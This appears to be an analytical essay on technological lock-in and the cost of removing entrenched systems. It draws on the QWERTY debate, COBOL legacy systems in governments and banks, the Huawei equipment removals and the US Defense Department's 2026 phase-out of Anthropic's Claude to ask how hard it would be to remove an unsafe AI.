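The answer also depends on whose harm counts. Suppose removal would cost the insurer £3 million and avoid an expected £1 million of harm to itself and £9 million to other people. The insurer has no financial reason to act, but society would gain a net £7 million. Liebowitz and Margolis define inefficiency by total social benefit, so by their test this is a third-degree failure if someone could arrange the removal at an acceptable cost.

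### Why the critics expect escape

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because when people know of a better outcome, somebody has a reason to bring it about. They illustrate this with another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B. B improves faster and is the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people use it, but each newcomer compares today's payoffs and picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if people knew all the payoffs and expected a large market, they could all choose B from the start. If someone owned B, they could also pay the first users to adopt it and recover the money from later ones.

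The history of video recorders supports them. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, which held more tape and could record for longer. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Beta by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Sony's early lead did not last, even in a market with increasing returns, because buyers could see an advantage they cared about and large companies could profit from promoting it.

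If one AI vendor's model proves unsafe, a rival might likewise pay for the customer's migration and recover the cost from later fees. But the prospect of fees gives nobody a reason to pay for removing AI altogether, because a company that goes back to human assessors won't be paying them. The people whom the AI might harm would gain from its removal, but they may be numerous, scattered and unaware of the danger. The market mechanisms that Liebowitz and Margolis describe are therefore much more reassuring about replacing an unsafe model than about removing AI altogether.

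Margolis and Liebowitz also draw their evidence mainly from private markets, and in a 1998 encyclopedia entry they wrote that less is known about path dependence elsewhere. No competitor can take claimants away from a benefits agency, so the argument from profit is weaker there.

### The defenders' reply

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) accused the critics of circular reasoning. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. In David's view, this amounts to saying that markets cannot fail because they would correct any failure. The profitable choice for one firm, given the history it has inherited, may differ from the choice that would have been best for everyone.

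This is a fair objection to the general argument, but less so to McCloskey's question. A firm's failure to switch is evidence against the claim that the firm could recover its costs in ten days, though it does not prove that society has the best keyboard.

David also disputed who bears the burden of proof. Economic theory gives reason to expect efficient outcomes only under certain conditions, and increasing returns violate them. David argued that once a historian has shown that a market had increasing returns, critics must show that the outcome was nevertheless efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis put the burden on those who allege a failure, requiring them to identify a feasible alternative that would have been worth its cost. Few historical cases provide enough information to satisfy either side, which helps explain why the dispute lasted so long.

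David's most useful argument for understanding AI entrenchment concerns the cost of living with a bad choice. He observed that owners of old software usually find it cheaper to patch the system again than to replace it. If a patch costs £2 million and a new system costs £10 million, the owner might choose the patch each time, but after eight patches it has spent £16 million and still has the old system. Each patch may have been the right decision at the time, but assessing only the latest one misses most of the cost of the original choice. David's own example was the work done before 2000 to repair programs that stored years as two digits. Firms had put this off for as long as they could, and he expected the world to spend $300 billion on it.

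He also thought that economists had spent too much time on QWERTY, and offered light-water nuclear reactors and pesticide-intensive farming as more important cases. He did not work through the evidence for them there, so they suggest where to look for harmful lock-in but don't establish how common it is. Neither side has a representative sample for estimating how often people keep a technology they know is bad and could afford to leave.

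### Sweden changes sides

People can sometimes abandon a standard together even when nobody can abandon it alone. Arthur's working paper uses driving as its simplest example of increasing returns, because once most people drive on one side of the road, a small payment will not persuade anyone to try the other. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, although its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, more than four-fifths of voters opposed a change, but parliament approved one in 1963. The whole country changed sides early on 3 September 1967.

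Preparation took about four years and is usually said to have cost a little over 600 million kronor. The government had to move road signs and traffic lights, rebuild junctions and bus stops, replace or convert buses whose doors would now open into traffic, and teach millions of people the new rule.

Both sides could cite this case. People did correct a known disadvantage once they judged the benefits worth the cost, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But it took an act of parliament, and no driver or car maker could have done it for profit. Conditions were also favourable, because drivers were switching to a complete alternative that worked in neighbouring countries. Removing an AI from many organisations at once might require similar authority and a common deadline, and there might be no equally good substitute. The four years this change took would be a long time to wait if the AI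 were dangerous.

### When everyone delegates to AI

In Arthur's model, a technology gets better for its users as it spreads. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts the equation to a technology that may get worse. The choice is now between delegating work to AI with little checking and using it more carefully. The payoff from delegating is

U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A)/C_A + r n_A.

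Here n_A is the number of people who delegate, P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort delegation takes, and r is the gain from each additional person working the same way. Hila assumes that quality falls as delegation spreads, because undetected errors multiply and people lose the ability to judge the output.

The payoff from delegating can rise even while quality falls, which gives people more reason to delegate. Suppose the payoff is quality divided by effort, plus 0.5 for each person who delegates. Effort is 2, and quality starts at 80 and drops by 0.4 with each delegator. With nobody delegating, the payoff is 80/2 = 40. With 100 people delegating, quality has halved to 40, but the payoff is 40/2 + 50 = 70. If each delegator added only 0.1, the payoff would instead fall from 40 to 30, and delegation would become less attractive as it spread. This kind of lock-in therefore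 requires the gain from doing what others do to outweigh the loss of quality per unit of effort.

Hila compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all checked their work, but each person does better by skipping the checks. A careful analyst who takes three days over a report may lose clients to colleagues who deliver in one. In this model, entrenchment can grow without any vendor raising switching costs, because as delegation spreads, fewer people can do the work without AI or at least notice when it is going wrong.

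Hila thinks a lasting minority of people who insist on checking could prevent this outcome, as could professional norms or an employer's rules on audits and disclosure.

The model is theoretical, with no data or simulation behind it. Its equation gives a payoff for delegating but omits the payoff for working carefully, which the argument needs to determine when a person would switch from one to the other. Hila also writes that quality may improve at first and decline only after delegation passes some threshold, but in the accompanying formula quality falls from the start.

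To test the model, researchers would need to estimate how much people gain from delegating when others do, and how quality changes as more people delegate. Studies of people who lose access to AI can test the assumption that delegation erodes skill. To test the rest, researchers could follow similar teams that delegate to different degrees and record their errors and whether the careful workers stop checking.

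## COBOL systems in governments and banks

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has collected cases of old systems that their owners want to leave. In 2019 and 2025 it asked agencies which old systems most needed modernising, and in 2025 it also checked what had happened to the systems on the 2019 list.

### Federal systems that agencies want to replace

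GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) scores 69 systems nominated by 24 large agencies on 16 attributes, such as age, programming language, vendor support, security risk and operating cost. The 11 systems with the most points were between 23 and 60 years old. They process taxes, run payrolls, manage defence contracts and help to operate dams, at a combined cost of about $754 million a year. Eight use outdated languages, and seven have known security weaknesses that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the systems.

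These figures describe systems in trouble rather than federal software in general. The top 11 are old and often written in COBOL partly because systems received points for their age and programming language. The scores also measure how badly a system needs replacing, which may differ from how hard it is to replace.

The follow-up on the ten systems that GAO identified as most critical in June 2019 better shows how difficult modernisation is. By February 2025, the agencies had finished modernising three of them.

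| Agency | Age of system in 2019 (years) | Status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 14 | Finished in fiscal year 2020 |
| Small Business Administration | 17 | Finished in April 2023 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 34 | Finished in September 2024 |
| Homeland Security | 8–11 | In progress, no completion date |
| Interior | 18 | Expected in August 2027 |
| Transportation | 35 | Expected in 2026 |
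| Social Security Administration | 45 | At least two more years |
| Education | 46 | Expected in September 2025 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 | Expected by the end of fiscal year 2035 |
| Treasury | 51 | Expected in 2028 |

In 2019, the three finished systems averaged about 22 years old, and the other seven about 36. That fits the idea that replacement gets harder with age, but ten systems are too few to establish it, and the youngest has no completion date.

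Agencies did somewhat better with the full list of 65 systems they nominated in 2019. GAO reports that by February 2025 they had finished 28, were working on 34 and had not started on three. If they kept finishing the same fraction of the remaining systems each year, half of the original list would be finished after about seven years. The pace may well slow, though, because agencies probably finish the easier projects first.

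Some of this delay is due to poor management rather than high switching costs. Only three of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had a complete modernisation plan, which by GAO's standard includes milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Agencies often neglect that decision. The tax service had identified 107 legacy systems for retirement by December 2023, but had no specific plan for decommissioning 105 of them. Without such a plan, an agency can finish the new system and still have to pay for the old one. At the Department of Education, keeping one old student-aid system longer than planned cost at least $26.5 million.

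GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring agencies to write such plans. By February 2026, according to GAO's latest status note, Congress had not acted.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has had plans and money to replace its old health-record system, but still uses it. It has tried to modernise the system four times since 2001, and abandoned the first three attempts because of concerns about planning, cost and how long they were taking. The fourth, which uses a commercial product, began in 2017. The department installed the product at one hospital in October 2020 and at four more sites in 2022, then paused the rollout in April 2023 after complaints from veterans and clinicians. It added one more site in March 2024, and that December announced plans to resume at four others. Seven years into the fourth attempt, six sites were using the new system, and users at the first five were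 still generally dissatisfied.

The old system is written mostly in MUMPS, a language designed for hospitals, so COBOL is not to blame for the failures. A department can want to leave a system, pay for a replacement, and find that the replacement suits its staff less well than what they have, so the failures do not show that the old system is good.

### Social Security's plans to leave COBOL

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits to almost 70 million Americans. In 2016 its inspector general's office told Congress that the agency had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, plus millions in other languages. The agency has had two very different plans for replacing the code.

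In October 2017 the Social Security Administration started a five-year plan to replace its core systems. A year later its acting inspector general, Gale Stallworth Stone, told Congress that relying on decades-old code was an "unsustainable path", Federal News Network reported. She also described early improvements from a new system for disability cases, the agency's second attempt to build one.

When the pandemic came, the agency needed more services that people could use from home, so its revised plan of June 2020 added some projects and paused others. PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language* describes this as a turn towards projects that the public would see. Core replacements often stall this way, because a better website helps people within the year, while pensioners see no difference when a new payment engine works perfectly.

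Nearly seven years later, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024) reported that the agency had no approved strategy for replacing or retiring its legacy systems and no adequate process for identifying them. The accounting firm Ernst & Young, which did the audit, also found that the agency had not kept planning and cost records for some of the projects it sampled, so the agency could not tell whether the money had achieved anything.

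In March 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then associated with Elon Musk, had a much faster plan to move the Social Security Administration off COBOL within months. MS NOW's opinion piece *DOGE’s new plan to overhaul the Social Security Administration* predicted that the plan would certainly fail. It also argued that COBOL on modern mainframes may be the right tool for much of the agency's work, and that the agency should keep improving the system piece by piece. If that is right, part of the old code survives because it suits the agency's work.

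Little public evidence shows what became of the fast plan. Frank Bisignano, who took over the agency in May 2025, told Congress in June 2026 about shorter telephone waits, a smaller backlog of disability claims and online accounts that are available day and night. His *Statement for the Record* (Bisignano, 2026) mentions neither COBOL nor a replacement of the core systems. He would probably have mentioned a completed migration among his achievements, but the omission does not prove that the agency dropped the plan.

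### Why the code is hard to replace

A team replacing the Social Security code would first have to work out what the code does. It issues Social Security numbers, manages payments and calculates what each person should receive, according to *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, Reader Supported News' repost of the WIRED article. A former senior technologist at the agency said in the article that even minor changes could cause failures across several programs. Many of the rules come from statutes, which the team could look up. But the code also contains decades of decisions about cases the statutes did not foresee, and the agency may have recorded some of them nowhere else.

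The volume of code is a smaller obstacle than working out which odd-looking lines are mistakes and which are rules that somebody's pension depends on. If a programmer could understand 1,000 lines a day, 60 million lines would take 240 working years, or one year for a team of 240. An agency of this size could afford that, and AI translation tools might reduce the cost.

The people who understand these COBOL systems are leaving, even as the amount of code to maintain grows. An agency official named Brune told Federal News Network that it is hard to hire programmers who know COBOL, so the agency has to train its own, which takes time away from its main work. He also said that each small addition leaves "more and more older code to maintain".

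The team must also find everyone who uses the system's output. States rely on Social Security data to run food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The agency knows about these large users, but it may have forgotten others. Suppose a state office wrote a program in 1994 that reads a date of birth starting at the forty-first character of each record. If the new system puts an extra field before the date, the state's program will read the wrong characters, and the agency may not learn of the error until someone loses their benefits.

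Moving the data raises a similar problem, because a record's meaning can depend on conventions that the file does not state. In the 1980s the agency built its own database system in COBOL and assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. The agency had no date of death for tens of millions of people who would be over 100. In early 2025 Musk and his team claimed that these people were receiving benefits, an error that Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden, two Democratic senators who opposed the fast plan, pointed out in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). A programmer who made the same mistake during a migration could build it into the new system. The senators also warned that other agencies' data could not adequately replace lost wage histories.

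The agency has to do all this while payments continue. Its 2017 plan compared the work to rebuilding a plane in flight. According to Bisignano, the agency's online accounts used to close for 29 hours a week and now never do. This is better for customers but leaves engineers fewer quiet hours for migration work.

Finally, the team has to prove that the new system pays people correctly. The usual method is parallel running, in which both systems calculate the same payments and staff investigate every difference. Warren and Wyden note that an error rate of 0.1% would affect almost 70,000 people. If each case took a clerk half an hour to resolve, one month's comparison would take about 35,000 hours, or a year's work for 17 clerks. Some of the differences would come from old mistakes in the COBOL system, and the agency would have to decide whether to reproduce them or correct them and change people's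 pensions.

Testing a sample takes less work but misses rare cases. If 3,000 randomly chosen payments all match, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. It would need about 300,000 matching payments to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, which would still mean up to 700 wrong payments. Testers can do better by deliberately choosing unusual cases, but only if they know which unusual cases the old code handles.

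An organisation can overcome these obstacles if it has enough help or the system is small enough. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it had replaced a COBOL payroll system after working with two other agencies for eight months, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Replaces COBOL Payroll System With Cloud Platform*. Staff mapped what depended on the old system and tested the new one from end to end. The account comes from the department and gives no cost. A payroll is also easier to check than a benefits system, since employees notice quickly when their pay is wrong.

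### What old systems cost in the 2020 recession

An old system can work well for decades and then fail when circumstances change. The best evidence comes from unemployment insurance, which American states administer separately. All 50 states once ran it in COBOL, and 22 of them had moved to newer systems by 2020.

In March 2020, the pandemic brought far more claims than any state had received before, and Congress then changed the rules for paying them. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, used the difference between states to estimate what the old systems cost. Michael Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared daily credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states before and after 13 March 2020, when the federal government declared an emergency. In simplified form, his main model is

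spending = β(COBOL × after) + γ(Republican share × after) + state effect + day effect + error.

"COBOL" is 1 for the 28 states with old systems and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 from 13 March onwards. State effects remove permanent differences between states, and day effects remove whatever happened to the whole country on a given day. β is the additional change in spending in COBOL states. The Republican share of the 2016 vote stands in for how cautious people were about the virus.

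Navarrete estimates that β was −2.8 percentage points over the rest of 2020. The gap peaked at 4.4 points 11 weeks after the declaration and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay also rose 2.1 points more in COBOL states. However, delays were also severe in the states with newer systems, which paid more than 15% of claims that late in each of the last six months of the year.

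Before the pandemic, states whose unemployment insurance systems ran on COBOL paid a slightly smaller share of claims late than other states did. An audit measuring only speed in 2019 would have given them no reason to replace those systems. The weakness appeared when claims surged and programmers had to change the rules quickly. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code. The number of claims it rejected for human review rose from 50,000 to 100,000 a year to more than 250,000, and the state expanded the unit that handled them from 16 people to 140.

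The old systems also limited what Congress could do. Policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages, but an adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that making this change in state systems would have greatly delayed payments. Congress instead added a flat $600 a week to every recipient's benefits, and most recipients received more than they had earned at work.

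The estimated national cost has fallen substantially. Faceless Bureaucrat's *COBOL and Our Government* (2021), a blog post, quotes an early draft that put the loss of gross domestic product (GDP) at $181 billion in 2012 dollars. Navarrete (2024) gave at least $105 billion in 2019 dollars, and the May 2026 draft gives at least $40 billion. The 2024 and 2026 drafts use the same 2.8-point effect, but the 2024 calculation covers 13 March to the end of December, while the 2026 one covers only the 121 days from April to July when the $600 supplement was available. That change alone would reduce $105 billion to about $43 billion, so the newer figure is lower mainly because it uses a more cautious period.

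The 2.8-point estimate is less certain than its precision suggests. States did not adopt new systems at random. COBOL states were more Democratic, and their residents stayed at home more, which would have reduced spending whatever language the unemployment office used. Controlling for the Republican vote reduces the estimate from 4.1 points to 2.8, so politics accounts for about a third of the raw difference, and the control may not remove all of its effect. Navarrete also randomly relabelled 28 states as COBOL states 1,000 times. Compared with those results, the real one was significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. COBOL is also a proxy for old systems in general, which often had poor websites too.

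The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Navarrete cites research by Peter Ganong and colleagues, which found that the whole $600 supplement raised national spending by 2.7%. Slower administration in COBOL states would therefore have had to cut spending about as much as cancelling the supplement. This is not impossible, because Navarrete's estimate includes knock-on effects on other people's incomes, and some workers may have given up on claiming. But the additional delays he measured seem small for such a large fall, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

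Even a much smaller loss would have justified replacement. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 to modernise its system for at most $16.5 million over four years, and Navarrete calculates that 28 such contracts would cost less than $500 million. If the true loss was only $10 billion and such a shock comes once in 50 years, the average loss would be $200 million a year, which would repay the modernisation in less than three years. The contract price may be too low, since these projects often overrun, but replacement would still be justified at three times the price.

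States had reason to replace the systems, but a replacement benefits others more than the agency that pays for it. The losses fell on claimants and the shops where they would have spent the money, much as the risk in the earlier insurer example fell mostly on other people.

### Two bank migrations

Banks disclose less about their systems than governments do, and the figures available instead are poor. Two of the most popular are that 95% of cash-machine transactions rely on COBOL and that 220 billion lines of COBOL are in use. MS NOW repeats both without a source. Even if accurate, neither figure measures what a bank would have to spend to stop using COBOL.

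In 2008 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would spend A$580 million over four years to replace its core banking system, which keeps the accounts and records every deposit and withdrawal. The work took about five years and cost more than A$1 billion. The bank moved its accounts in stages, and the new system could update balances immediately instead of overnight.

The project went far over budget, but the bank could easily afford it, having made a profit of about A$7 billion in the 2012 financial year alone. If a hundred banks each paid more than A$1 billion for such a project, they would spend over A$100 billion, not including the cost of replacing old systems at governments and insurers.

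The British bank TSB had a much worse experience. It had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2013 but still rented its computer systems from Lloyds, a competitor. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and built it a new platform, and Lloyds agreed to contribute £450 million towards the move. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB transferred its 5.2 million customers' records almost all at once.

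TSB's data transferred intact, but the new platform malfunctioned. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, some customers saw other people's details, and branches had trouble serving customers. TSB did not return to normal until December. It reported that the failure cost £330 million in 2018, and it lost about 80,000 customers. In 2022, British regulators fined it £48.65 million and noted that it had paid £32.7 million in compensation.

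The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB's board commissioned to investigate, criticised the decision to move nearly everything in one step and found that engineers had tested the platform's performance in only one of its two data centres. A slower migration would have been safer, but TSB would have paid Lloyds for longer and run two platforms at once. Once the new platform opened, TSB could not easily go back, because every payment customers made on it put the records at Lloyds further out of date.

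Both banks successfully replaced their old core banking systems, and neither tried to do without one, so their costs are the costs of replacement. A bank that operated without such software altogether would need clerks and ledgers for millions of accounts, and no large bank has kept these as a fallback.

The difference between the two outcomes also shows why a single estimate of a switching cost can mislead, since a manager has to consider a small chance of disaster as well as the budget. Suppose a migration is budgeted at £300 million, with a 10% chance of a failure that costs another £400 million. Its expected cost is £340 million, but the manager who approves it may lose their job if it fails, and will get little credit for avoiding the slow decline of the old system. TSB's chief executive resigned in September 2018 after its failed migration. Managers who remember that may keep an old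 system even when migrating would be worth the risk for the bank.

### The year-2000 repair

In the late 1990s, organisations around the world repaired programs that stored years as two digits, David's example of patching old software. In 2000, unrepaired programs would have read 00 as 1900, and one calculating a pensioner's age might have produced a negative number.

Programmers had two main ways to fix two-digit years. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored records and every program that read them. Or they could leave the records alone and add a rule to interpret them, for example that 00 to 49 means 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 means 1950 to 1999. This method, called windowing, was quicker because it avoided changing the data, but it only postponed the problem, in this example until 2050.

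The Social Security Administration began its Year 2000 repairs in 1989, earlier than most organisations. It worked through more than 30 million lines of code, and at the end of 1998 President Clinton announced that its systems were ready. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments spent about $100 billion on the problem. Few serious failures followed, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

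The repair shows that organisations can act on old software when they face a fixed deadline. Managers usually postpone such work because one more year with the old system seems harmless. Here they knew when the harm would occur and could demonstrate it by setting a test computer's clock forward. In the notation used earlier, p was close to 1 for any program with the defect, and waiting would not make the repair cheaper.

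Programs had to be able to handle the year 2000 by a fixed deadline, and the cheapest way to meet it was often to repair existing ones. Some companies bought new software instead, but many others spent heavily on repairing old code, which left them with recently tested systems, exhausted budgets and less reason to replace the code. A deadline for making an AI system safe could likewise entrench the system if a patch is enough to satisfy the rule. That would be fine if the patch worked, but an unintended goal is harder to find and test for than a two-digit year.

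The repair also allows a rough estimate of how fast one legacy system grew. Social Security had more than 30 million lines of code in the late 1990s and more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, which suggests growth of up to 4% a year. The two counts may not cover the same programs, and the cost of replacement may not rise in proportion to the code. If that cost did rise at about 4% a year, it would double in about 18 years, a much slower rate of growth than the 60% a year in the earlier invented example.

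### Systems that nobody calls legacy

These cases come from a biased sample. GAO asked agencies for the systems that most needed modernising, so software that an agency had easily replaced in 1995 could not appear. Important software that is easy to replace disappears before anyone calls it legacy, as does the worthless software that Böhm and colleagues mention.

The bias can be very large. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems installed in 1975, 900 are easy to replace and 100 are hard. Each year, owners replace 15% of the remaining easy systems and 2% of the remaining hard ones. After five years, about 490 systems remain, and fewer than a fifth of them are hard to replace. After 50 years, about 36 remain, and practically all of them are hard to replace. Someone who studied only those 36 might conclude that software is nearly impossible to replace, although that was true of few of the original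 systems.

Most AI systems in organisations today are new, so they resemble the original 1,000 more than the 36 that survived. We can learn from COBOL's history what an entrenched system looks like and what it costs to leave one, but not what fraction of today's AI systems will become entrenched. Publicity also distorts the record, because a failed migration like TSB's leads to inquiries and fines, while a successful one may produce only a press release.

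The state unemployment systems are a better sample for this purpose because they include every state, whether or not it kept its old system. All 50 began with COBOL, and 44% had replaced it by 2020. This suggests that even essential government software is often replaceable, though replacing it can take decades. The state systems are weaker evidence about ordinary business software, because few companies run anything as complicated as a state benefits system, and those that do can usually change it without waiting for a legislature to fund the work.

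## Removal by government order: Huawei equipment and Claude in US agencies

The owner of an old COBOL system can usually put off replacing it for another year, but governments sometimes order organisations to stop using working technology by a deadline. These orders cover both easy and hard cases, so they avoid part of the selection problem that comes from studying only old software that has survived. They also let us compare the time allowed with the time the work took.

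### Chinese equipment in telephone networks

Huawei and ZTE are Chinese companies that make equipment for telephone networks. Many small American carriers bought it because it was cheap. US officials worried that the Chinese government could use it to spy on calls or shut networks down. In March 2020 Congress created a programme, commonly known as "rip and replace", to pay small carriers to remove and replace the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, runs the programme.

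The first cost estimates were far too low. In September 2020 the FCC reported that carriers expected to spend about $1.8 billion, of which $1.6 billion appeared eligible for reimbursement. Congress provided $1.9 billion. By July 2022 the FCC had approved costs of $4.98 billion, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion. Part of the increase came from Congress's decision to admit larger carriers, and labour and equipment also became more expensive.

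The FCC had enough money to pay the smaller carriers about 39.5% of their approved costs, so a carrier with a $40 million project would have received $15.8 million and had to find the other $24.2 million itself. Carriers had a year to finish after their first payment, but the FCC granted many extensions. By early 2024, only a handful had certified that they were done, and about 40% had told the FCC they could not finish without more money. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, nearly five years after it passed the original law.

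A carrier that could not afford new equipment could have complied by switching off its old equipment, but its customers would have lost service. Most carriers in this position therefore kept the old equipment running while they waited for money. The government could legally end the use of equipment it considered dangerous, but it was unwilling to leave rural areas without telephone service.

The British government gave its operators longer. In January 2020 it gave them three years to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which routes calls and holds customer data. That July, after American sanctions restricted Huawei's supply of chips, it also told them to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

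In October 2022 the government moved the deadline for the core from 28 January to 31 December 2023, adding eleven months to a three-year job. BT reportedly missed the later date too for some of its older 2G and 3G services. The government left the 2027 deadline unchanged.

A long deadline makes this kind of replacement cheaper because equipment wears out anyway. If network equipment lasts ten years and its ages are evenly spread, an operator would replace about 70% of it within seven years without an order, but only 10% within one year. A government can get that saving only if it thinks it can tolerate the danger for seven years.

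### The order to drop Claude

The US Defense Department replaced Anthropic's language model, Claude, in about seven months. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps analysts find targets. GZERO Media (2026) dates that integration to July 2025, so the department had used Claude in Maven for less than eight months when the removal order came.

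The Pentagon wanted contract terms that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

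The department said it feared that Anthropic might change Claude or disable it during an operation. This danger differs from that of a misaligned AI, but it put managers in a similar position. They had to remove a system that its users valued and that had not yet caused the harm the department feared.

Many of those users objected. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for an article that Military Times published. One contractor said the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Another said recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

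Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said that colleagues were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, nobody wanted to end a career over it.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department would need more than a month just to begin moving its operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

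Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had said about 90% of the work had been moved. On 5 October the department announced that it had finished. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | Stage |
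|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump orders a six-month phase-out |
| 17 March | 18 | More than a month needed to begin moving Iran operations |
| 8 June | 101 | Replacement models still in testing |
| 2 September | 187 | The chief information officer's 180 days run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael estimates that 90% has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The department announces that use has ceased |

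The department overran its own 180-day limit by 33 days, or about 18%. That is a small delay by the standards of government software, and the job took much less time than Saunders had suggested. He was speaking generally, and contractors who expect to do the work have some reason to describe it as difficult. The department may also have saved some time by hurrying its approvals and checking the new systems less carefully. No public evidence shows whether they got the usual scrutiny.

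Michael's 90% figure is also hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. It could refer to programs, users or contracts, and the remaining tenth could have included the most important work. Taken at face value, the figure suggests that the last part went only slightly slower than the rest. At the average pace of the first 195 days, the remaining 10% would have taken about 22 days, and the department announced the end after 25.

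### When Maven moved

Michael also told reporters on 10 September that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". That would mean the work had moved by early July, though the department had still been testing replacements only a few weeks earlier. This is possible, particularly if Palantir had prepared for the switch.

However, several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence in the week before it announced the end, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting. They said the model also supported operations against Iran and was part of Maven, where it and other language models helped identify possible targets. One person said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the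 dispute.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration in Maven made it hard to remove quickly. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* attributes the extra month to Maven. But according to TVN24, the BBC wrote that the reason for the extra month was unknown, so Punto Informatico may only have inferred its explanation from remarks like Kahn's.

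Both accounts could be true. Palantir might have moved Maven's standard workflows by the summer while some analysts continued to use Claude alongside them. TVN24's wording also leaves unclear whether the sources saw Claude working inside Maven in that last week or were describing how the department had used it over the year. If they saw it working inside Maven that week, Michael was wrong to say that all of the work had moved.

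Michael had reasons to present the change as quick and painless. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified its exclusion, and the appeals court had not yet ruled. The BBC's sources were anonymous and may have wanted to keep Claude. Their claim that the department kept using Claude until about the end is credible, since Michael himself estimated that a tenth of the work still had to move in September. The public evidence does not settle the matter for Maven, because nobody has published the number of requests it sent to Claude each month.

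It is also unclear whether use ended on 5 October. On 20 November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. His reply, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), ruled out war activities, supply-chain activities and the uses that Anthropic refuses to allow, but not other uses. In May he had described Mythos, a model good at finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling. The 220 days are therefore best read as the time it took to end ordinary operational use.

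Parts of the Defense Department even seem to have started using a new Anthropic model during the phase-out. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late June that parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the department, had lost access to Mythos 5. Anthropic published the model's safety documentation only that month, more than three months after the order.

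### What took the time

Changing the model itself was apparently easy, but changing everything around it was slow. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine put the time at minutes.

Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said the company would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as replace the model. To search large amounts of data, staff elsewhere in the Pentagon had created their own agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. They expected to lose these agents when they moved to another supplier.

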